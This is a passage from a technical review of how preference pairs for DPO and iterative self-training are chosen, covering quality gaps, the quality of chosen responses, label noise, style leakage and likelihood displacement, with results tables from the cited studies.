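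Two recent papers try to make SPIN more stable as the policy approaches the references. According to *SPACE* (2025), the loss becomes a constant when the gap between the reference answers and the policy's samples vanishes, so any policy counts as optimal and training can drift. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) identifies the same problem when the policy's sample is identical to the reference. To address it, *SPACE* optimizes the rewards of the reference answers and of the policy's samples separately, instead of the difference between them.

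Long responses are seldom identical, so drift is more likely to come from pairs of nearly equal quality, which still produce full-sized updates. A more stable loss should reduce this drift, but it doesn't raise the quality the model can reach as long as the reference answers remain the target.

Tsai and colleagues recorded how soon a policy catches up when a judge compares it with the references every round. GPT-4o's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

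| Round | Llama-3.1-8B samples | References for Llama | Mistral-7B samples | References for Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 | 4.86 | 3.48 | 5.03 |
| 2 | 4.43 | 4.42 | 3.93 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 4.52 | 4.26 | 4.13 | 4.66 |

Llama caught up with the references after one round of training, while Mistral was still behind after two. The references' scores fell between rounds even though GPT-4o had written them all in advance. Each round used different prompts, which may have been harder, and the judge may also have scored the references lower when they appeared beside better responses. In a separate test on AlpacaEval 2, the final Llama policy won 388 comparisons against GPT-4o and lost 416, so it roughly matched the model that wrote its references.

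The larger of Rosset and colleagues' two runs is the longest with references, at six rounds of about 100,000 new prompts each. Orca's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.0% after the first round, 22.9% after the fourth, 32.1% after the fifth and 33.1% after the sixth. Its MT-Bench score peaked at 7.42 in the second round and ended at 6.97. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were still better than Orca's on AlpacaEval after six rounds, so answers from a strong enough reference model can remain better than a small policy's for many rounds.

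## Does the size of the gap matter, or the quality of the chosen response?

Many of the experiments so far favor wide gaps, but most ways of widening the gap also improve the chosen response. If a developer draws eight samples instead of two and pairs the best with the worst, the chosen response will be better on average, and the rejected one worse. If quality follows a bell curve, the better chosen response accounts for exactly half of the extra gap on average. So when wider pairs train a better policy, the policy may have learned from the contrast, or it may have had better responses to learn from. In the second case, finding better chosen responses would help more than finding weaker rejected ones.

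*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods make the quality gap between paired responses as large as possible, while others use pairs with minimal differences.

### Changing one side of the pair at a time

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct tests. For each prompt, they collected five responses from existing datasets and other models and scored them with a trained reward model. The responses formed five quality tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst. On 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, the tiers' average scores were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. Only the differences between these scores are meaningful. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on different combinations of tiers, and did the same with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model's win rate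 was 12.7%.

| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback: score gap | UltraFeedback: win rate | Open Assistant 2: score gap | Open Assistant 2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best / high | 2.3 | 33.6% | 1.8 | 19.6% |
| Best / medium | 3.3 | 34.2% | 2.3 | 19.3% |
| Best / low | 4.0 | 34.5% | 4.0 | 19.2% |
| Best / worst | 7.6 | 36.5% | 5.0 | 20.9% |
| High / worst | 5.3 | 30.9% | 3.2 | 17.4% |
| Medium / worst | 4.4 | 26.7% | 2.7 | 17.0% |
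| Low / worst | 3.6 | 25.8% | 1.0 | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, when the chosen response was the best one, raising the rejected response from the worst tier to the high tier lowered the win rate by only 2.9 points. When the rejected response was the worst one, raising the chosen response from low to best increased the win rate by 10.7 points.

The chosen response accounts for less than the full 10.7 points, because the gap also grew from 3.6 to 7.6. In the runs with the best response as chosen, each extra point of gap added about half a point to the win rate. At that rate, the wider gap accounts for about 2 of the 10.7 points. Two of the UltraFeedback runs allow a direct comparison because their gaps were similar. "Best over low" had a gap of 4.0 and a win rate of 34.5%, while "low over worst" had a gap of 3.6 and a win rate of 25.8%.

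The rejected response still had some effect. Pan and colleagues conclude that its quality has no consistent effect. The Open Assistant 2 results fit that conclusion, but on UltraFeedback the win rate rose with each drop in the rejected response's quality.

Improving the chosen response also has a smaller advantage over worsening the rejected one on other benchmarks. Pan and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness. On UltraFeedback, lowering the rejected response's quality from high to worst raised the average of these four scores by 2.2 points, and raising the chosen response's quality from low to best raised it by 2.9. On Open Assistant 2, the same changes added 0.3 and 2.4 points. A reward model may give high scores partly for a style that AlpacaEval's judge also rewards, which would exaggerate the value of a better chosen response on that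 benchmark.

### Changing the gap and keeping the chosen responses

Pan and colleagues also built six datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality. Some of the datasets share chosen or rejected responses.

| Chosen: average score | Rejected: average score | Score gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
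| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

With the same chosen responses, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Higher-quality chosen responses added much more at similar gaps, with gains of 8.7 points when the gap was about 3.5 and 7.1 when it was about 1.4.

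Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap adds 3.0 to 4.6 points when chosen quality is constant, but the chosen responses in those comparisons were not equally good. The 4.6-point difference is between the first and fourth rows, whose chosen responses scored −2.98 and −3.56. Comparing both with the second row shows that improving the chosen responses while keeping the same rejected ones added 3.2 points, and making the rejected responses worse added the other 1.4.

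Sorting the 13 UltraFeedback runs in the two tables by the average score of their chosen responses also sorts them by win rate, without exception. For example, a run whose chosen responses averaged −3.56 with a gap of 1.34 had a higher win rate than one whose chosen responses averaged −4.18 with a gap of 4.4. Among runs with the same chosen responses, those with wider gaps always had higher win rates, but usually only slightly. Gains as small as 0.8 and 1.4 points could be noise, since Pang and colleagues report standard errors of up to 1.8 points for single models on the same benchmark.

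### What the theory predicts

Pan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the importance of the chosen response, based on the formula that predicts SPIN's overshooting. In its general form, with chosen and rejected responses drawn independently from the distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the fully trained policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

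When the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the fraction is 1 everywhere and the policy learns nothing. Pan and colleagues argue that once the distributions clearly differ, making the rejected responses even worse may change little. A bad answer that never appears among the chosen responses already has a fraction close to zero. They also conclude that the policy can't become much better than its chosen responses.

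That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula when β is small. Suppose that the quality of the chosen, rejected and reference-model responses follows three bell curves with the same spread. The final policy's average quality is then

$$\mu_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\beta}$$

where $\mu_w$, $\mu_l$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the three averages. In this case only the gap matters. Making the chosen and rejected responses better by the same amount has no effect, and the policy can become far better than either.

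*Differential Information Distribution* uses a related result to derive the ideal source of rejected responses when the chosen ones come from the reference model. By this account, a small gap in the right direction is enough. In the bell-curve example with β at 0.1, improving the policy by one standard deviation requires rejected responses only a tenth of a standard deviation worse than the chosen ones.

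Actual training stops long before this endpoint, so the formula can't settle the dispute. But the strong effect of chosen responses in the experiments needs another explanation. Improving the chosen responses may add useful content that the policy rarely produces, while making the rejected responses worse may mostly add mistakes it already avoids.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) raises a different objection, that the rejected response can dominate the loss. Halving the rejected response's probability lowers the loss as much as doubling the chosen one's, and a probability can keep halving indefinitely but can't rise above 1. DPO can therefore reduce its loss mainly by making rejected responses less likely. The quality of those responses may still matter little, because making a bad answer less likely may affect the policy in much the same way as making a terrible one less likely.

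### Why some gap is still needed

Two earlier results seem to show that the size of the gap matters. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, benchmark scores rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, and Xiao and colleagues got poor win rates from pairs only one standard deviation apart.

Both studies are consistent with Pan and colleagues' results if training needs a minimum gap, beyond which the quality of the chosen response matters more than widening the gap further. In both studies, the benefit of a wider gap eventually tapered off, and in Yu and colleagues' rubric experiment, the pairs with the widest gap barely beat random pairs that also had a clear gap.

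Pang and colleagues tested what happens with no score gap at all. They trained two models with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose responses had identical scores, using either two good responses or two poor ones. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Starting model | Before DPO | Two good responses | Two poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
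| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

Good chosen responses made little difference without a gap. The datasets were small, but the result supports a minimum.

Another test is to train a model to imitate the chosen responses, without any contrast. Doing this with all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate to 0.3%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 9.4%. The drop is so large that the training settings may explain part of it. Pan and colleagues got nearly the same result from imitation as from DPO with fresh rejected samples, but they used only the best available response to each prompt. Chosen responses can apparently make up for the missing contrast only if they are good enough.

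The right minimum is harder to determine. Pan and colleagues got good results with an average gap of 1.34, but their reward model's points don't convert into Xiao and colleagues' standard deviations. The two experiments also used responses from different sources. Xiao and colleagues sampled from the policy, and in their narrowest pairs the rejected response was better than the policy's average. Training against that response may discourage good behavior. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests the same explanation for the two datasets that made its policy worse, which paired chosen responses from a 72B model with rejected ones from a 32B or a 14B model. During training, both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable. A minimum gap may therefore seem necessary partly because it helps avoid rejecting responses that are better than the policy's own.

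### Does a better chosen response ever stop helping?

The evidence still conflicts on how much it helps to improve the chosen responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* grouped its 21 datasets by which Qwen 2.5 model had written the chosen responses, then compared the best result from each group. DPO gained from better chosen responses until they were about as good as the policy's own, and further improvements added little. Imitating the chosen responses, by contrast, helped only when they came from a model stronger than the policy, and it helped more as that model got stronger. Even so, the best DPO run with chosen responses from the 3B model gained more than imitating the 72B model did.

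Both studies started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the policy can't explain their disagreement. The choice of benchmarks doesn't fully explain it either. Pan and colleagues found the largest effect of chosen quality on AlpacaEval 2, while the other study averaged 11 benchmarks. But in that other study, training on the Qwen pairs also gave a higher score on AlpacaEval 2 alone than training on the *Tulu 3* data (36.1% compared with 32.8%), although GPT-4o rated the Qwen pairs' chosen responses lower on average (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44).

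The two findings may be consistent but cover different ranges of chosen-response quality. In Pan and colleagues' data, raising the average score of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points to the win rate. Raising it from −2.98 to −0.93 added only 1.5 points, although the gaps were similar and the score improved by nearly as much. If the policy's own responses score around −3, both findings fit a pattern in which better chosen responses help a lot up to the policy's level and much less above it. Scoring the policy's responses with the same reward model would show whether they do.

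How the researchers obtained better responses may also matter. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best response to each prompt, while the Qwen experiments switched to a larger model for every prompt. The first method selects directly for high reward-model scores, which may be closer to what AlpacaEval's judge scores highly.

The answer affects where a developer doing iterative training should spend money. If raising the quality of chosen responses beyond the policy's own level doesn't help, the policy's best samples are good enough, and the developer mainly needs a clearly worse response to pair with each. If it does help, better reference answers or more samples are worth paying for even when the gap is already wide.

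### A gap's value for learning and its value for labeling

A wide gap may teach the policy more when the label is correct, and it also makes a correct label more likely. Pan and colleagues mainly measured the first benefit, because a strong reward model had already sorted the responses into tiers and most labels were probably right even in pairs with narrow gaps. The reward model wasn't perfect, and its rankings disagreed with a prompted language model's on 10,000 prompts, but training on the reward model's choices gave better results.

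A weaker judge would make the gap more valuable. Suppose the true quality gap is 1.3 points in one dataset and 3.5 in another. If the judge's error on each response has a standard deviation of 1 point, the bell-curve model gives label accuracies of 82% and 99%. With a standard deviation of 3 points, they fall to 62% and 80%. In late rounds, when the judge's error is large compared with the differences between responses, a wide gap could be important for accurate labeling even if it adds little to learning.

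In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for wide gaps because preference labels are noisy. Preference datasets usually record one vote per pair. If 60% of annotators would prefer the first response, a single vote records that preference as certain. Estimating such a split to within 10 percentage points would take dozens of votes, so Lin and colleagues suggest keeping only pairs with clear preferences.

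They support this with a formula for the error in a pair's loss. If Δ is the difference in reward and *p* = σ(Δ) is the chance that an annotator prefers the better response, then recording one vote for that response as a certainty changes the loss by

$$(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Lin and colleagues conclude that the error shrinks as preferences become clearer. But their derivation treats the error's two factors as unrelated, when both depend on the gap, Δ. The product of the two is zero for an exact tie, peaks when Δ is about 1.3, and then declines. Their conclusion holds up better for the gradient, which is what changes the policy. The error in the gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, which falls from 45% when *p* is 55% to 5% when *p* is 95%.

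Lin and colleagues' filter, called Preference Difference, first trains a model on all the pairs and uses it to estimate the reward gap in each one. For DPO, this is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The filter then drops the pairs with the smallest gaps. To check whether the estimated gap reflects how clear a preference is, they had GPT-4 label 512 human-labeled pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest estimated gaps, and on more than half of those in the fifth with the largest. Its agreement with the human labels rose from below 50% in the first group to 83% in the second.

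With DPO on Llama-2-7B, the filter clearly helped. GPT-4 compared the model's responses with the human-preferred responses in a test set:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.1% |
| All pairs | 66.8% |
| Best random subset (90% of pairs) | 62.2% |
| Best filtered subset (60% of pairs) | 73.6% |

The 73.6% is the best of several filter settings, so it probably overstates the benefit. When Lin and colleagues filtered the data for training reward models for reinforcement learning, performance generally dropped once they kept less than about half the data. They suspect that the models learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs.

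*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that large margins improve the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. It also removes pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. This filter catches apparent labeling errors but doesn't require a wide gap.

These filters don't show whether the gap or the chosen response matters more. Dropping pairs with narrow gaps removes doubtful labels, but it also tends to keep pairs with better chosen responses, and Lin and colleagues did not control for the quality of those responses. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that a judge's skill at selecting the best response doesn't guarantee good training data, because DPO trains only on the pairs that the judge's scores produce.

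### An experiment to separate the effects

A better experiment would vary the gap, the quality of the chosen response and the rate of labeling errors separately. Researchers could sample many responses from the policy and have experts or a much stronger judge estimate their quality. They could then build pairs with two levels of chosen quality, one near the policy's average and one well above it, and three sizes of gap. They would label each set three times, once with correct labels, once with labels from an ordinary judge and once with labels from a weak judge.

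The correct labels would show how much the policy learns from a wider gap. If narrow pairs then worked as well as wide ones, the gap would matter mainly because it helps the judge. If narrow pairs still did worse, the policy would need contrast even with a perfect judge. Comparing the two levels of chosen quality at the same gap would show whether better chosen responses keep helping once they exceed the policy's level. Raising the quality of the chosen response at a fixed gap also raises the quality of the rejected one, so the researchers would need to report both.

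The experiment should run for at least three rounds, because a pair can become more or less useful as the policy changes, and a gap that works in the first round may be too narrow or too wide by the third. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 5,000 training pairs would improve two small models on separate validation data, and found that a pair could help one model and harm the other. Pairs in the middle third of estimated value worked best, while those with the lowest values made the models worse at telling good responses from bad and those with the highest led to overfitting.

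A small laboratory could manage this experiment. Two levels of quality, three gaps and three kinds of labels make 18 combinations. Running each for three rounds, with three repeats, would take 162 training runs. At the speed Pan and colleagues report, one run on their UltraFeedback prompts takes about seven hours on a server with eight GPUs, so the training would take about seven weeks on one such server. Sampling and expert judging would add to that. The hardest part would be finding pairs with a wide gap in the later rounds, since the policy's own responses may no longer differ enough.

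## What else separates the two sides of a pair, and how far it moves the model

The two sides of a pair seldom differ only in quality. The heating engineer's answer about the radiator may be better than the policy's, but it may also be shorter, have no headings and use trade terms. The DPO loss doesn't separate these differences from quality. Supporters of outside responses expect the policy to learn mostly from the wider quality gap, while skeptics expect it to learn whatever marks the source, such as length, format or phrasing.

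### The same responses with different labels

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained policies on one set of responses labeled in two ways. Two outside models each answered 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one version, the reward model ArmoRM labeled every pair, and the stronger model won about 70% of the time. In the other, the stronger model's response was always chosen. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

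| Policy | Before DPO | Stronger model always chosen | Reward model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12.6% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 14.2% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 16.1% | 16.8% | 22.4% |

The 17.8% comes from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 10.3%, which the appendix lists for a different pair of models, so the lower figure is probably a copying error.

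Letting the reward model decide also corrects some wrong labels, so source marks may not explain the whole difference. But the policies' writing suggests that source marks explain part of it. After Llama-2 trained on pairs that always favored Gemma-2-9B over Mistral-7B, five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji, and most of the others were symbols for bold text and bullet points. Several of these tokens were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

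Huang and Goyal also used GPT-4o-mini to identify the three most prominent differences between paired responses, and counted how many were improvements in relevant qualities such as correctness. In the training pairs, the share was 39.9% when the reward model determined which response was preferred and 36.3% when the source did. When they compared Llama-2's answers before and after training, the shares were 28.7% and 18.8%, so the gap grew from 3.6 percentage points in the training data to 9.9 in the trained model.

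A language model can treat a source's style as one broad feature. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) found that fine-tuning on one ChatGPT response strongly affected the model's predictions for other ChatGPT responses, even when their meanings were very different.

### How far a harmless habit could spread

The formula for DPO's ideal endpoint, which multiplies the reference model by the ratio of chosen to rejected density raised to the power 1/β, applies to habits as well as to quality. Suppose that ending with "Hope this helps!" is unrelated to anything else in a response. It appears in 80% of chosen responses, 20% of rejected ones and half of the reference model's. The odds of the habit after training are then

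$$\text{odds in the reference model}\times\left(\frac{\text{odds in chosen}}{\text{odds in rejected}}\right)^{1/\beta}=1\times\left(\frac{4}{1/4}\right)^{1/\beta}=16^{1/\beta}$$

At a β of 1, the odds are 16 to 1, so 94% of the policy's answers end this way. At a β of 0.1, the odds are about a trillion to one.

Only the chosen response has the habit in 64% of all pairs, and only the rejected response has it in 4%, which gives the ratio of 16. To predict those labels, DPO needs an implicit reward difference of log 16, or about 2.8, in favor of the response with the habit. At a β of 0.1, that takes a change of 28 in log-probability. Even a slight imbalance has a large effect at this endpoint. A habit in 55% of chosen and 45% of rejected responses would reach odds of 55 to 1.

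Real training stops far short of this. Developers use small learning rates and usually make only one or two passes over the data. A pair's weight also shrinks as the policy learns to separate its two sides. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-410M, for several passes over 5,000 pairs. The chosen response's lead in log-probability grew by 14.5, about half of the required 28, and that increase reflected every difference between the responses.

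The shrinking weight limits how much the policy learns the habit, but it can also limit what the policy learns about quality. If the habit alone gives the chosen response a lead of 2 in implicit reward, the pair's weight falls to about 0.12, and the other differences in that pair have little influence. When a single difference is perfectly consistent, even ordinary training can move the policy very far in that direction, as the earlier experiment with bold headings showed.

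### When the chosen response loses probability

Training can also move the policy away from both sides of a pair. The chosen response's probability can fall during preference training, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, for example from "Yes" to "yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The problem was familiar by early 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers that discuss it.

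Some displacement follows from arithmetic. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, the change in log-probability equals minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, so it cannot be positive. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Rafailov and colleagues concluded from this that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. This conclusion holds only if the chosen responses are typical of the reference model. The best of eight samples is not typical, so its probability can rise.

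Pairing very similar responses is one cause of larger displacement. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer "No" instead of "Never" to a single prompt. Over ten such runs, the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and training favors tokens whose lists match the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. For "No" and "Never", the subtraction can cancel much of what the words share, including their negative meaning.

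For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES:

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the representations that the model computes as it reads the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score predicts more displacement. When three models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

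Their safety experiment is closest to a late round of iterative training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge preferred refusals to answers that complied. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the model refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates also fell when both responses in every training pair were refusals, so a near tie can do harm even when its label is right. But training on increasingly similar responses doesn't always have this effect. The self-rewarding policy of Wang and colleagues kept improving while its responses grew more alike.

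### What happens when the rejected response is improbable

Off-policy pairs bring a different risk, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. The earlier argument that a very improbable rejected response has almost no effect assumed a simplified policy with one score for each whole answer, but a real policy picks one token at a time. Once the two responses diverge, each continues in its own context, so at those positions in the rejected response, the only push is downward on the rejected tokens.

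Suppose that at one such position, four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the rejected response contains the last one. A training step of size *s* lowers that token's score by *s* and raises every token's score by *s* times its own probability. With *s* = 1, the probabilities become 68%, 25.2%, 6.8% and 0.02%. The top token gains 8 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain comes from the second and third tokens, which may have been good, because the rejected token had only 0.1 points to lose.

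Ren and Sutherland tested this on off-policy pairs with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In one run, the average log-probability of the policy's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the log-probability of almost every other response they tracked fell. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good answer, and concentrating probability on them can cause repetition. Ren and Sutherland warn that the consequences could be more serious in self-rewarding and iterative DPO, where the policy trains on its own output again.

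### Two strong models and a worse policy

Displacement also occurred with the two datasets in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that made the policy worse. Their preferred responses came from a 72B model and their rejected responses from a 32B or a 14B model. The suggested cause, that DPO suppresses good behavior when both responses are much better than the policy's own, can't be the whole explanation. The 32B and 14B models are also much stronger than the policy, yet training on pairs of their responses didn't leave the policy worse than it started. Similarity between the paired responses may have contributed, since models from one family trained on similar data may write similar answers. CHES scores for the 21 datasets would help test this.

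### A large score gap and a small distance

Huang and Goyal propose choosing pairs by how much of their difference is useful. Their measure, Distance Calibrated Reward Margin (DCRM), is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

Here *r* is the score gap, *e* is the edit distance in tokens, and *p* is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. In their data, the average *r* is below 0.05 and *e* + *p* is in the hundreds, so DCRM is roughly the score gap divided by four times the distance *e* + *p*, and halving the distance raises it about as much as doubling the gap.

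Across the trained models, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the score gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench.

Their selection method, best-of-N² pairing, computes DCRM for every possible pair in a pool and keeps the highest. The usual alternative keeps the pair with the largest score gap. The table compares the two on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, with the largest-gap result first in each cell:

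| Policy | Policy's own responses | Mistral-7B's responses | One response from each of two outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.4% / 22.4% | 15.5% / 17.4% | 16.2% / 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.8% / 24.8% | 19.4% / 21.7% | 21.7% / 24.5% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 27.0% / 28.1% | 23.0% / 26.7% | 24.4% / 26.1% |

DCRM did at least as well in every case, with gains from near zero to 3.8 points. With Llama-3.2's own responses, it reduced the distance by 24% but also reduced the average score gap by 15%. The main text reports larger gains for the last column, up to 4.5 points, because the baseline there had only one response from each outside model to choose from.

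Closeness alone has little value. When Huang and Goyal left out the score gap and picked the closest pairs, Llama-2 reached only 14.8%. Leaving out edit distance raised its score to 24.0%, though its results on the other benchmarks fell. The evidence therefore supports the general idea more strongly than it supports this exact formula.

DCRM is higher when the two responses are a small distance apart, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the warning about similar pairs. CHES measures similarity in the model's representations, not in wording, and a high DCRM also requires a score gap. A pair with a high DCRM could still have a high CHES score, so a developer could check both.

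### Comparing the schemes by distribution shift

The pairing schemes differ in which side is off-policy, how improbable it is, and what could give away its source:

| Scheme | Off-policy side | Probability under the policy | What can mark the chosen side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | Neither | Ordinary | The judge's biases |
| Best versus worst of N | Neither | Ordinary for small N; the worst of a large batch may be rare | The judge's biases |
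| Other models' responses, judged | One or both | Often low | The style of whichever model wins more often |
| Old checkpoint rejected | Rejected | Fairly high at first, then lower each round | Habits the policy has gained since |
| Smaller model rejected | Rejected, or both | Often low | Differences in length, format and fluency |
| Reference answer chosen | Chosen | Often low | The writer's phrasing and format |

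Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, changed the source of each side separately. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. The on-policy pairs were the best and worst of eight samples, as judged by GPT-4 with the correct solution at hand. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks on two test sets:

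| Chosen | Rejected | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Keeping both sides on-policy worked best for both models. For the 13B model, an off-policy rejected response did more harm than an off-policy chosen one, as the squeezing effect predicts. The 33B model didn't show this pattern, and purely off-policy pairs came second for it. In all three off-policy versions, the source also determined the label, so the experiment can't separate the effect of improbable text from the effect of source marks.

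Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to a gradient that grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. They differentiate the loss with respect to probability, which a network does not adjust directly. With respect to log-probability, the gradients for the two responses are always equal in size.

Among the off-policy sources, these problems are probably mildest for an old checkpoint. It writes much like the policy, especially in early rounds, which may help explain why old rejected responses worked well for Wang and colleagues. A much smaller model from another family writes text that is both improbable under the policy and recognizable by its style. Random and best-versus-worst pairs avoid both problems, but after convergence they carry the greatest risk of displacement caused by similar responses.

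### Ways to reduce the shift

The density-ratio formula suggests balancing the marks that separate the two sides. A habit that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses has a ratio of 1, so the ideal solution leaves it unchanged. For length, balancing means that the chosen response is the longer one as often as the rejected response is. A length cap like the one in LLM-jp-4 limits the size of the difference but not its direction, so the policy can still learn to write longer answers if the chosen response is slightly longer in 80% of pairs. For source, balancing means letting each model supply both chosen and rejected responses. He and colleagues found that this worked far better than fixed roles when the score gaps were not deliberately matched.

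Minimal edits also remove most irrelevant differences, but picking the closest pairs by distance alone worked poorly, which suggests that the edit must change something important. Minimal edits may also cause displacement. Two nearly identical responses have almost equal sums $H_w$ and $H_l$, so their CHES score is near zero, the highest possible value for two sums of equal size. Edit distance didn't predict displacement in UltraFeedback, but that dataset's responses come from many models and are seldom near copies.

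A developer could also have the policy rewrite outside responses in its own words, though the evidence for this is indirect. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, pairs written entirely by one outside model usually worked better than pairs with one response from each of two outside models. For Llama-3.2-1B, best-versus-worst pairs from Gemma-2-9B gave 24.6%, compared with 20.0% for pairs that combined a Gemma response with a Mistral response, even though the mixed pairs had a wider average score gap. It may therefore matter that both responses have the same writer, as they would if the policy rewrote both. Rewriting only one could replace the old difference in style with a new one. A weak policy may also lose what made the original answer good, so the judge should score the rewritten versions again.

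Other remedies change the training instead of the pairs:

- **Weighting:** *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes Weighted Preference Optimization, which gives more weight to pairs that are probable under the current policy.
- **Fine-tuning on both sides first:** Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude in 60%. But Mouiche and Bahi found that it didn't stop the chosen responses from losing probability in Pythia-410M.
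- **Gating:** Mouiche and Bahi reduce the push against a rejected response once it has become improbable.
- **Filtering or an added loss:** In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering stopped working when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs, which makes it costly.

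### How to detect harmful shift

A growing lead for the chosen response is not enough to show that training is going well. Mouiche and Bahi measured how the log-probabilities of different responses changed in Pythia-410M:

| Method | Chosen response's lead | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both sides, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
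| DPO with gating | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ordinary DPO produced the largest lead of the three, but it also made the chosen responses about 150,000 times less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* measured the shift in the whole output distribution of a model that describes images.

The 2025 paper reports a total variation distance of about 0.45 under standard DPO, meaning that roughly 45% of the probability had moved to different tokens. The most likely token often ended up with over 80% of the probability. Giving less weight to easy rejected responses reduced the shift.

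Training is supposed to change the model, so a large shift isn't necessarily harmful. To check for harm, a developer could set aside some prompts before each round, save several of the policy's responses to them, and have an independent judge or experts grade those responses. The saved responses will lose probability on average, for the same arithmetical reason as before, so the developer would compare how much the good and poor ones lose. If the good responses lose as much as the poor ones, the policy is changing without learning to favor good responses over poor ones.

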